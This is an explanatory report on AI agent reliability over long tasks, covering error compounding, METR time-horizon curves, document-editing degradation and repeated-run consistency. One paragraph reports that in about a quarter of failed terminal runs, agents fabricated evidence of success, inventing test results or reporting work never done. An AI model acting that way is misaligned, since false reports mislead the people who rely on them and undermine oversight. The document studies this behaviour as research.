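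They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Later agents corrected 35% of the claims, made 19% less inaccurate, left 21% false and made only 7% worse. They deleted another 11%, so part of the improvement came from leaving things out. They also spoiled or needlessly removed 4% that had been right. Average factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%.

The fall from 0.42 to 0.27 overstates the benefit of passing work from one agent to the next, because the agents were different models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3, which had the highest hallucination score of the three, always came first, and that LLaMA, which had the lowest, always came third. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried the models in all six orders. GPT-5.3's hallucination score was about 0.33 when it came last, compared with 0.42 when it came first, and its accuracy was almost the same. This suggests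 that earlier drafts by other models did help, but by about 0.09 rather than 0.15. The drop in accuracy may also reflect LLaMA's weaknesses rather than an effect of working in a chain.

The topics also made errors easier to correct, because a model can check a false claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training. The second agent in the booking example can't check the fare that way.

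In data analysis, an agent may clean a table in one turn and use it in the next ten, so later steps often have only the earlier result to go on. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classified the turns that agents got wrong in long tasks of this kind. Errors specific to long tasks, such as forgetting or mishandling earlier results, made up 52% of the total for GPT-5.4 and as much as 69% for another model. In the largest group of these errors, the agent did the current step correctly but started from a wrong earlier result.

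### From the first error to the first symptom

An inherited error does more damage the longer it stays hidden. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of programming and system tasks in which agents typed commands into a terminal. The runs came from seven models released in 2025, each in three harnesses, and 1,184 runs failed. A language model drafted labels for each failed run, and two people then reviewed the full record and settled the labels.

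The reviewers marked the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never got back on course (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps.

In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and the agent took the lack of output as success. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message, that the folder was not a repository, came at step 23, when the agent tried to commit the finished files to version control.

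Zhao and colleagues conclude that visible signs usually appear about ten steps after the decisive error. That figure is the difference between two medians, which may not match the delay in a typical run. For example, the median step for the decisive error and the median step for the point of no return are five steps apart, but the median gap between the two events within a run was only one step. The runs also varied widely. The agent had no step in which to recover in 39% of them, but 239 remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

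"Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent didn't recover, though recovery may have been possible. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) took a more experimental approach to 47 failed coding runs, estimating the chance of success at different points by having the agent continue from each one many times. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, similar to step 7 of 27. The point of no return came a median of six steps later. This longer window may partly reflect the method, which counts a run as recoverable if some of the repeated attempts succeed.

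The most common cause of a decisive error in Zhao and colleagues' study was a false premise, an unverified assumption about the task or the environment, which accounted for 31% of failures. One agent saw the message "sudo: not found" and concluded that it lacked permission to create the shared folder it needed. The message meant only that sudo, a program for running commands as an administrator, was missing. The agent then created the folder in the wrong place and carefully set its access rules, so most of its later work was useless even though it was done competently.

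A run can still succeed after an early error. Of the successful runs, 71% included at least one error from which the agent recovered, usually within a few steps. Successful agents were also much more likely to act on signs of trouble.

Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the agent passed the point of no return. In 24%, the agent noticed that something was wrong but spent most of the remaining steps repairing the wrong thing, for a median of 21 steps. Other agents repeated the same approach or ran checks that could no longer change the outcome.

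In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence that it had succeeded. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return. A hallucination can therefore result from an earlier error as well as cause one. An agent that cannot finish the task may invent test results or report work it never did, and whoever relies on that report starts the next task from a false premise.

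## How success falls with task length in METR's data

If small errors compound, agents should fail more often on longer tasks, and the product rule predicts how fast their success rate will fall. The most widely used data for testing this come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has given the same tasks, mostly in programming, to dozens of models and to human professionals. It summarises each model's results as a time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed a given percentage of the time, usually 50% or 80%.

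### How METR measures a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals who average about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary mean.

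Some tasks have no usable human times, so an expert estimates their length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%. The share is much higher among the longest tasks, with human times available to METR for only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more.

Each model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results. Alexander Barry gives its formula in a note for METR (2026). It is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which is the same as

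P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is one half. The horizon for any other success rate s is

h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β),

so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can run. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. Repeating a task doesn't make it count as longer. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves.

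The product rule uses the number of steps, but METR's data contain only how many minutes each task takes a person and the result of each whole run. Those minutes can replace the step count in a test of the rule only if a task that takes a person twice as long gives the agent about twice as many chances to fail.

The estimates are also imprecise. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, warns in a note for METR (2026) that horizons also depend on the kind of work. They are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

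### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate over the length of a task. For every minute that the task would take a human, the agent runs the same small risk of failing. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive material halves with each half-life:

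P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon.

This is the product rule with human minutes in place of steps. Using minutes avoids having to decide what counts as a step, since a 60-minute task has the same predicted success rate whether one divides it into six parts or sixty. The rule also explains why an agent that completes one day's work half the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time.

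Under the product rule, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data. He also found that the exponential curve fitted METR's published success rates roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

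Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents failed at long tasks because those tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and because agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Human professionals' success rate seemed to fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so the predicted rate at 12 hours was about 6%, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but he noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern. He added that agents' results could have a similar problem if some tasks are easier than others per minute of human time.

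### A hazard that falls with task length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It has one more parameter than Ord's curve. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k).

The extra parameter, k, sets the shape of the curve. When k is 1, the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rate falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model.

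In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler version.

Ord describes the models' shape values (k) as clustered around 0.6, while Hamilton puts the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. Both give about 0.37 for humans. Neither found that k changed much as models improved. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rate was lower at every task length.

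To see what the shape implies for other success rates, set P(success) equal to s and solve for t:

t/T₅₀ = (ln(s) / ln(0.5))^(1/k).

For 80% success, the fraction in brackets is 0.322. A shape of 1 leaves it unchanged, while a shape of 0.6 raises it to the power 1.67, which gives 0.15. The table shows the 80% and 99% horizons as shares of the 50% horizon.

| Shape (k) | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
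|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 0.32 | 1/69 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 1/110 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 1/1,160 |
| 0.37 (humans) | 0.05 | 1/93,000 |

Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 changes the 99% horizon by a factor of ten. At the upper end of Hamilton's range, Ord's original rule of thumb for 80% success is still nearly right.

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower shape value does better on tasks longer than the horizon and worse on shorter ones.

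### The measured gap between 50% and 80%

METR's figures for recent models can be compared with these ratios. In the table, the GPT-5 results come from tdo's post in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on LessWrong, and the Claude Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from percentages in Barry's note.

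| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

All four ratios are below 0.32, and the last two are also below the 0.15 that a shape of 0.6 would give. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a shape value closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was so long and its 80% horizon so ordinary. Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models, which puzzled Ord.

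METR's method of fitting the curve may be part of the answer. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even these. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Barry tested this by changing Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to about 0.22.

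A mistake in METR's fitting method also flattened the curves slightly. METR corrected it in March 2026, after publishing the figures for the first three models in the table.

Errors in the task lengths flatten the curve as well. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A task listed at one hour might take three, so a model will fail some tasks that look short and pass some that look long. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. On the full set of tasks, four curves then gave Opus 4.6 a ratio between 0.17 and 0.20, which corresponds to a Weibull shape of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, close to Ord's summary. Barry stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

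The constant-hazard rule therefore seems to overstate the 80% horizon by a factor of about two. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, the rule gives an 80% horizon of 77 minutes, while a shape parameter of 0.6 gives 36 minutes.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

The choice of curve matters more at higher success rates. The table starts from GPT-5's original 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and shows what each curve implies at other success rates. The logistic curve's slope is set to match GPT-5's 80% horizon.

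| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task | Success on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 min | 2 min | 9% | 0.07% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 21 min | 7 s | 23% | 6% |
| Logistic | 25 min | 29 s | 26% | 13% |

The Weibull and logistic curves give nearly the same 80% horizon and nearly the same success rate on eight-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of four. The gap can be larger between the curves actually fitted to METR's data. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's.

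The data don't show which curve is right. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits slightly better, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. Barry compared a dozen or so methods by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, but several others, including the Weibull, did similarly well. Other tests have been no more decisive. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, a 2026 study of mathematical programming puzzles, compared exponential decay with METR's logistic curve and found that the two ranked models almost identically and produced horizons of the same order of magnitude.

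Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take far more data. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than its whole suite contained. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every 99% horizon as zero.

Some agents may not have a high-reliability horizon. Barry cites research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. An agent that failed 2% of tasks, however short, would have no 99% horizon. The three curves in the table don't allow for this, because they all approach certain success as tasks get shorter. This matters for anyone planning to delegate work because, as Kwa notes, some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

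### Harder tasks or less reliable runs

Hamilton read the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, and the title of Ord's second essay describes hazard rates that decline "as a task goes on". METR's data can't show that the hazard falls during a run, because each run contributes only a pass or fail and nobody records when it went wrong. The curve compares an agent's success on two-hour tasks with its success on different tasks that take four hours, rather than following one run from its second hour to its third.

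Mixing different kinds of tasks can by itself produce a falling hazard, as mixing easy and hard runs does. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its hazard is constant on each kind, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32 for both. If METR pooled the results, the 50% horizon would be 91 minutes and the 80% horizon 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. A Weibull curve with a shape of about 0.75 has the same ratio, although the agent never becomes more reliable during a run.

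METR's repeated runs suggest that success rates differ greatly between tasks. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If each run had instead been like a coin toss, GPT-5 would have passed all six attempts on about 1.6% of tasks and failed all six on another 1.6%. The six results would have matched on about 3% of tasks, but METR found that they matched on two thirds. For most tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the result therefore depended more on the task than on chance errors during the run.

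Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across all 26 models and 228 tasks, with 83% of the sets of repeated runs unanimous. If runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right success rate for every task of a given length, the expected share would be about 60%, which is high because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model.

A 50% time horizon is therefore a poor guide to an agent's chance of completing any particular task. If the agent has failed a task six times out of six, trying again is unlikely to help. A user who could recognise the tasks it always completes could delegate them with some confidence. Chance errors matter most in the remaining third, where the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

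None of this rules out compounding within a run. Ord pointed out in his first essay that the hazard could be constant within every task even if it doesn't look constant in the pooled data. It could even rise during each run, as self-conditioning would predict, and still appear to fall across tasks. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by recording when runs go wrong, or by making the same kind of task longer and keeping everything else fixed.

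The human value of 0.37 has the same weakness, because METR's human results combine people of different ability with tasks of different difficulty. The low value may only reflect a more varied mixture, so it is weak evidence that people correct their mistakes better than agents do.

### When a longer task is no harder

In a critique published in October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian also question whether human time is a good measure of task length. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all models, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

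Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Under the product rule, an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks should complete only about 21% of 30-minute tasks, if those contain 15 times as many steps of the same kind. In this range, the time a task takes a person evidently doesn't measure the number of steps at which an agent can go wrong.

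The flat stretch also makes some past progress look larger than it was. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly affects models with horizons of two to 15 minutes and makes almost no difference for the strongest models in the data.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they rescaled their own measure of each model's ability, it matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. But they warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again among tasks longer than those in the suite. Jonas Moss shows in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that four reasonable models of progress fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. He also argues that the published 80% horizons are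 wrong by an order of magnitude.

### Horizons of a working week

By early 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for METR's suite to measure reliably. The suite had few very long tasks, and most of their lengths were estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

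On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the assessment adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

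Growth on this scale shows that a fixed error rate per step within a task does not rule out long tasks, because the rate has kept falling with newer models. High reliability at a given task length still comes later than 50% reliability. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours and every horizon doubles each 3.6 months, then under a constant hazard the 99% horizon is now about 35 minutes and will reach 40 hours in 22 months. With a shape parameter of 0.6, the 99% horizon is now about two minutes and will reach 40 hours in about three years.

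Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's earlier horizons came entirely from tasks whose answers a program could mark right or wrong, which isn't possible for this kind of work.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

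Internal data from AI companies show how far the time horizons apply to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks for the company's staff without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The second group of tasks is about twice as long as the first. Under the product rule, doubling the length should square the success rate, so the rates for the longer tasks should be about 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were 13% and 35%. Success therefore fell more slowly with length than a constant hazard predicts, as it does in METR's data.

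The mix of tasks is again a likely reason. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks involving monitoring model training, but only 35% of those involving launching it and 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models for users. Staff may also delegate a long task only if it looks suitable for an agent.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's website, argues that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about work of this kind. It puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at OpenAI at about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. It puts Google's at about nine minutes, based on data that Google released with Gemini Argon. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

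The essay bases those extrapolations on a general index of model ability, which it converts into time horizons. The gap is smaller when compared with METR's own 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at about 15 times for OpenAI and 27 times for Google, though the models are different.

The two kinds of horizon also use different measures of human time. METR times people who are new to a task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. The essay accepts that an expert in the field might need only a tenth of that time. If so, this difference explains much of the gap between the extrapolations and the companies' figures, but a factor of three or four would remain.

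Differences in the tasks could explain the rest. METR's benchmark tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program scores them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole. In ordinary work, an agent also has more chances to make a silent error, because it may misunderstand an unstated requirement without failing a test.

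The comparison at 80% probably makes the real-work results look especially weak. Success at OpenAI fell slowly with task length, so the 80% horizon was much shorter than the 50% horizon. A Weibull curve through the two October figures, with each group placed at its middle length, has a shape parameter of about 0.44 and gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about ten minutes.

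The essay also claims that real-world progress is much slower than the benchmarks imply, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. But OpenAI's success rates over a longer period suggest faster progress. Fitting the same kind of curve to the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 35 minutes, so the horizon almost quadrupled in seven months, doubling every 3.7 months. That is close to METR's rate. This estimate is rough because the March horizon is well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data.

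Some of the rise may come from changes in the tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Success rates would have risen even without better models if staff learned which tasks suited an agent, but the figures would understate the models' improvement if staff gave them more ambitious tasks.

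## Measured reliability in long workflows and repeated runs

METR's curves compare short tasks with different, longer ones, so they can't show what happens as a single task continues. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this with DELEGATE-52, a test in which a language model repeatedly edits the same document. The score is the share of the original document that survives.

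### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Every edit in the test is reversible. In one example, a model splits the accounts ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, which contains the files but not the earlier conversation, it merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the test doesn't need a correct answer for each edit. Each run chains ten of these round trips together, making 20 interactions.

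The documents are real files from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. For each field, a program breaks the document into parts and compares them with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

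The table gives the scores of five of the 19 models. The last column shows what the score would be if every round trip preserved the same share of the document as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
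| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

The three best models lost about 5% of the document after two interactions and 25% after 20. Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 interactions was about half the document. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short test would not have shown this difference.

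All five models lost less than a constant rate predicts. It seems likely that this is because some documents are easier than others. The edits also repeat, because most documents come with fewer than ten, and an edit that has already destroyed something can't destroy it again. Agents repairing their errors could explain a similar slow decline in METR's data, but it can't explain this one, because each session starts from the latest version of the document and has no record of the original figures that earlier sessions altered. The losses continued in runs extended to 100 interactions, where GPT-5.4's score fell from 73% after 20 interactions to 59% at the end.

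The fresh sessions also rule out one form of self-conditioning, since the model never sees a history of its own answers. Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of a task from the length of the context. This distinction matters in DELEGATE-52, where the task is long but each context is fairly short. Errors still build up because they remain in the document from one session to the next.

### A few large losses

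Although the average scores fall smoothly, individual runs lose points unevenly. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least ten points. These failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss, while many other round trips left the document almost unchanged.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip. If that rate had stayed constant, 49% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth, but 38% did. Among runs with no earlier critical failure, the rate had dropped to about 2% per round trip by the end. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives 77%, but the actual figure was 50%. This pattern would be expected if fragile documents fail early and sturdier ones remain.

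Results varied greatly by field. After 20 interactions, 17 of the 19 models had preserved at least 98% of Python code, the study's threshold for calling a model ready for delegated work. Python was the only field in which most models met that threshold, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models also did well on repetitive, tightly structured files such as chess records, but worse on prose and on files with a varied vocabulary.

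Weaker models' errors were mostly deletions, while the strongest models' errors were mostly incorrect content rather than missing content. A person who checks that every entry in a ledger is still there would notice a deletion but could easily miss a changed amount. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may go unnoticed.

Larger documents degraded more. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files that the test normally includes made almost no difference to the score after two interactions, but raised it by six points after 20.

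When the researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, all four did worse, by an average of six points after 20 interactions. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. A program can move a thousand entries without retyping any of them, but the models rewrote files by hand more often than they ran code. Using the tools also required them to read two to five times as much text. The harness was basic, and the researchers had chosen edits that no short program could complete, so this is weak evidence about tools in general.

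These results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Models released since then probably score even higher.

### Does success fall faster than the product rule predicts?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. With the simpler harness, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours and 52.1% on longer ones.

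The product rule gives a geometric decline, and these averages don't seem to fall faster than that. To test the claim of a faster decline, Khanal and colleagues assume that tasks in the second group have twice as many steps as those in the first, and tasks in the third group four times as many. In one of their two examples, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of tasks in the first group, so the rule predicts 33% for the third, but the model completed 22%. In the other, Mistral Nemo's rate fell from 53.5% in the first group to 12.1% in the second, where the rule predicts 29%.

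Most of the other models don't fit the pattern. Under the same assumptions, only two of the ten did worse than the rule predicts on the third group, and one of those fell short by about two points. Between the first and second groups, six did worse than predicted, though two of the gaps were smaller than two points.

Averaging the models before applying the rule gives a different prediction from applying the rule to each model first. The table compares the two predictions. For the fourth group, the table continues the doubling to eight times as many steps.

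| Human time | Rule applied to the average model | Rule applied to each model, then averaged | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–30 minutes | 58% | 62% | 60% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 34% | 46% | 51% |
| Over 2 hours | 11% | 29% | 52% |

The third column is the fairer prediction because a mixture of strong and weak models, like a mixture of easy and hard runs, declines more slowly than its average suggests. The actual average is slightly below that prediction for the second group, slightly above it for the third and far above it for the fourth. The data support a fast early drop for some models, but not a general rule that reliability declines faster than geometrically.

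The levelling off at the end is also partly an effect of averaging. Between the last two groups, GLM-4.5 Air's success rate fell from 79% to 67%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 37% to 55%. Longer tasks can't make a model more reliable, so the fourth group must contain tasks that suited Llama better.

Khanal and colleagues also found that on longer tasks, more runs failed before completing the first part. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% in the shortest group of tasks to 25% in the longest. They take this as a sign that one error leads to others. But these runs had little time for errors to accumulate, so a more likely explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

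They also report that the strongest models were among the most likely to suffer a "meltdown", with a rate of 19% for DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks. Their detector looks for unusual variety in the tools an agent calls. At the published threshold, only five calls in a row that use at least four different tools can trigger it. An agent that searches, reads a page, writes a file and runs a program would meet that condition, while one stuck repeating the same call would not. The detector probably catches some confused runs, but it can't distinguish them from ordinary work that needs several tools.

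### Why document work held up better than software work

Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. From the shortest group of tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research. In document processing it fell only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71.

In document work, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because an agent can take in at once text that a person has to read slowly. A software task that takes a person the same time needs 15 to 25 calls. If an agent got 98% of calls right and a single wrong call made the task fail, it would complete 89% of tasks with six calls and 67% of tasks with 20. Completion rates in the two fields could therefore differ widely even if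 the error rate per call were the same.

DELEGATE-52 tested a different kind of work, so its finding that Python code survived better than almost anything else doesn't necessarily contradict this result. It measures whether a model can rearrange a file and restore it without damage, and code's strict structure helps with this. The longer software tasks in Khanal and colleagues' study include adding a login system that works across several parts of a program, where each change has to fit the others and pass tests. Knowing that a model is good at code is therefore not enough to predict either result.

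### Adding steps to the same task

Longer tasks usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, tried to control length itself. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task by the smallest number of actions that could complete it, so repeating a failed action 50 times doesn't make the task longer. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, from search to checkout.

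The researchers lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as a permission check before changing a file, or by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

The paper found no single task length at which agents break down. An agent controlling a robot might move one coloured cube reliably but fail completely when the task needed three steps, while agents on websites could handle a similar number of steps. The paper attributes such collapses to small errors that compound, but three steps are too few for small errors to have that effect. An agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete 86% of three-step tasks. To fail 95% of them, an agent that was equally accurate at every step would have to get only about 37% of steps right, which is inconsistent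 with moving one cube reliably.

The later steps must therefore be harder than the first one. In a stacking task, for instance, a cube that sits slightly off centre does no harm until the agent has to balance another on top of it. Single-step accuracy tests would miss this because each one starts from a clean arrangement.

Wang, Bai and colleagues also used a language model to label the causes of failure. As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as losing track of a condition in the instructions, accounted for a larger share of failures. The labels are only moderately certain. On 40 runs that people also labelled, the people agreed with each other at 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with the human labels was 0.84.

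### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

So far, the success rates describe single runs. Someone who uses an agent for the same job every day also needs to know how much the result varies from one run to the next. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, then over k runs

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(every run succeeds) = pᵏ.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass@k over eight independent runs is almost 100%, but pass^k is only 43%. Pass@k matters if a verifier can pick out a good result, as when a programmer has reliable tests, while pass^k matters if every run takes effect, as when an agent decides on refunds.

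The formula pᵏ applies the product rule to whole runs instead of steps, and differences between tasks make it inaccurate in the same way. Suppose an agent always completes nine of its ten tasks and always fails the other. Its average success rate is 90%, and it completes all eight runs on 90% of tasks, not the 43% given by 0.9⁸.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service requests. GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but only 25% in all eight of its runs. If it had had the same 61% chance of completing every task in each run, it would have completed about 2% of them all eight times. GPT-4o was unreliable overall, but its repeated successes came mostly from particular tasks that it could nearly always do.

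### Accuracy and consistency at Princeton

The most detailed measurements of this kind come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026), which tested 15 models on 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

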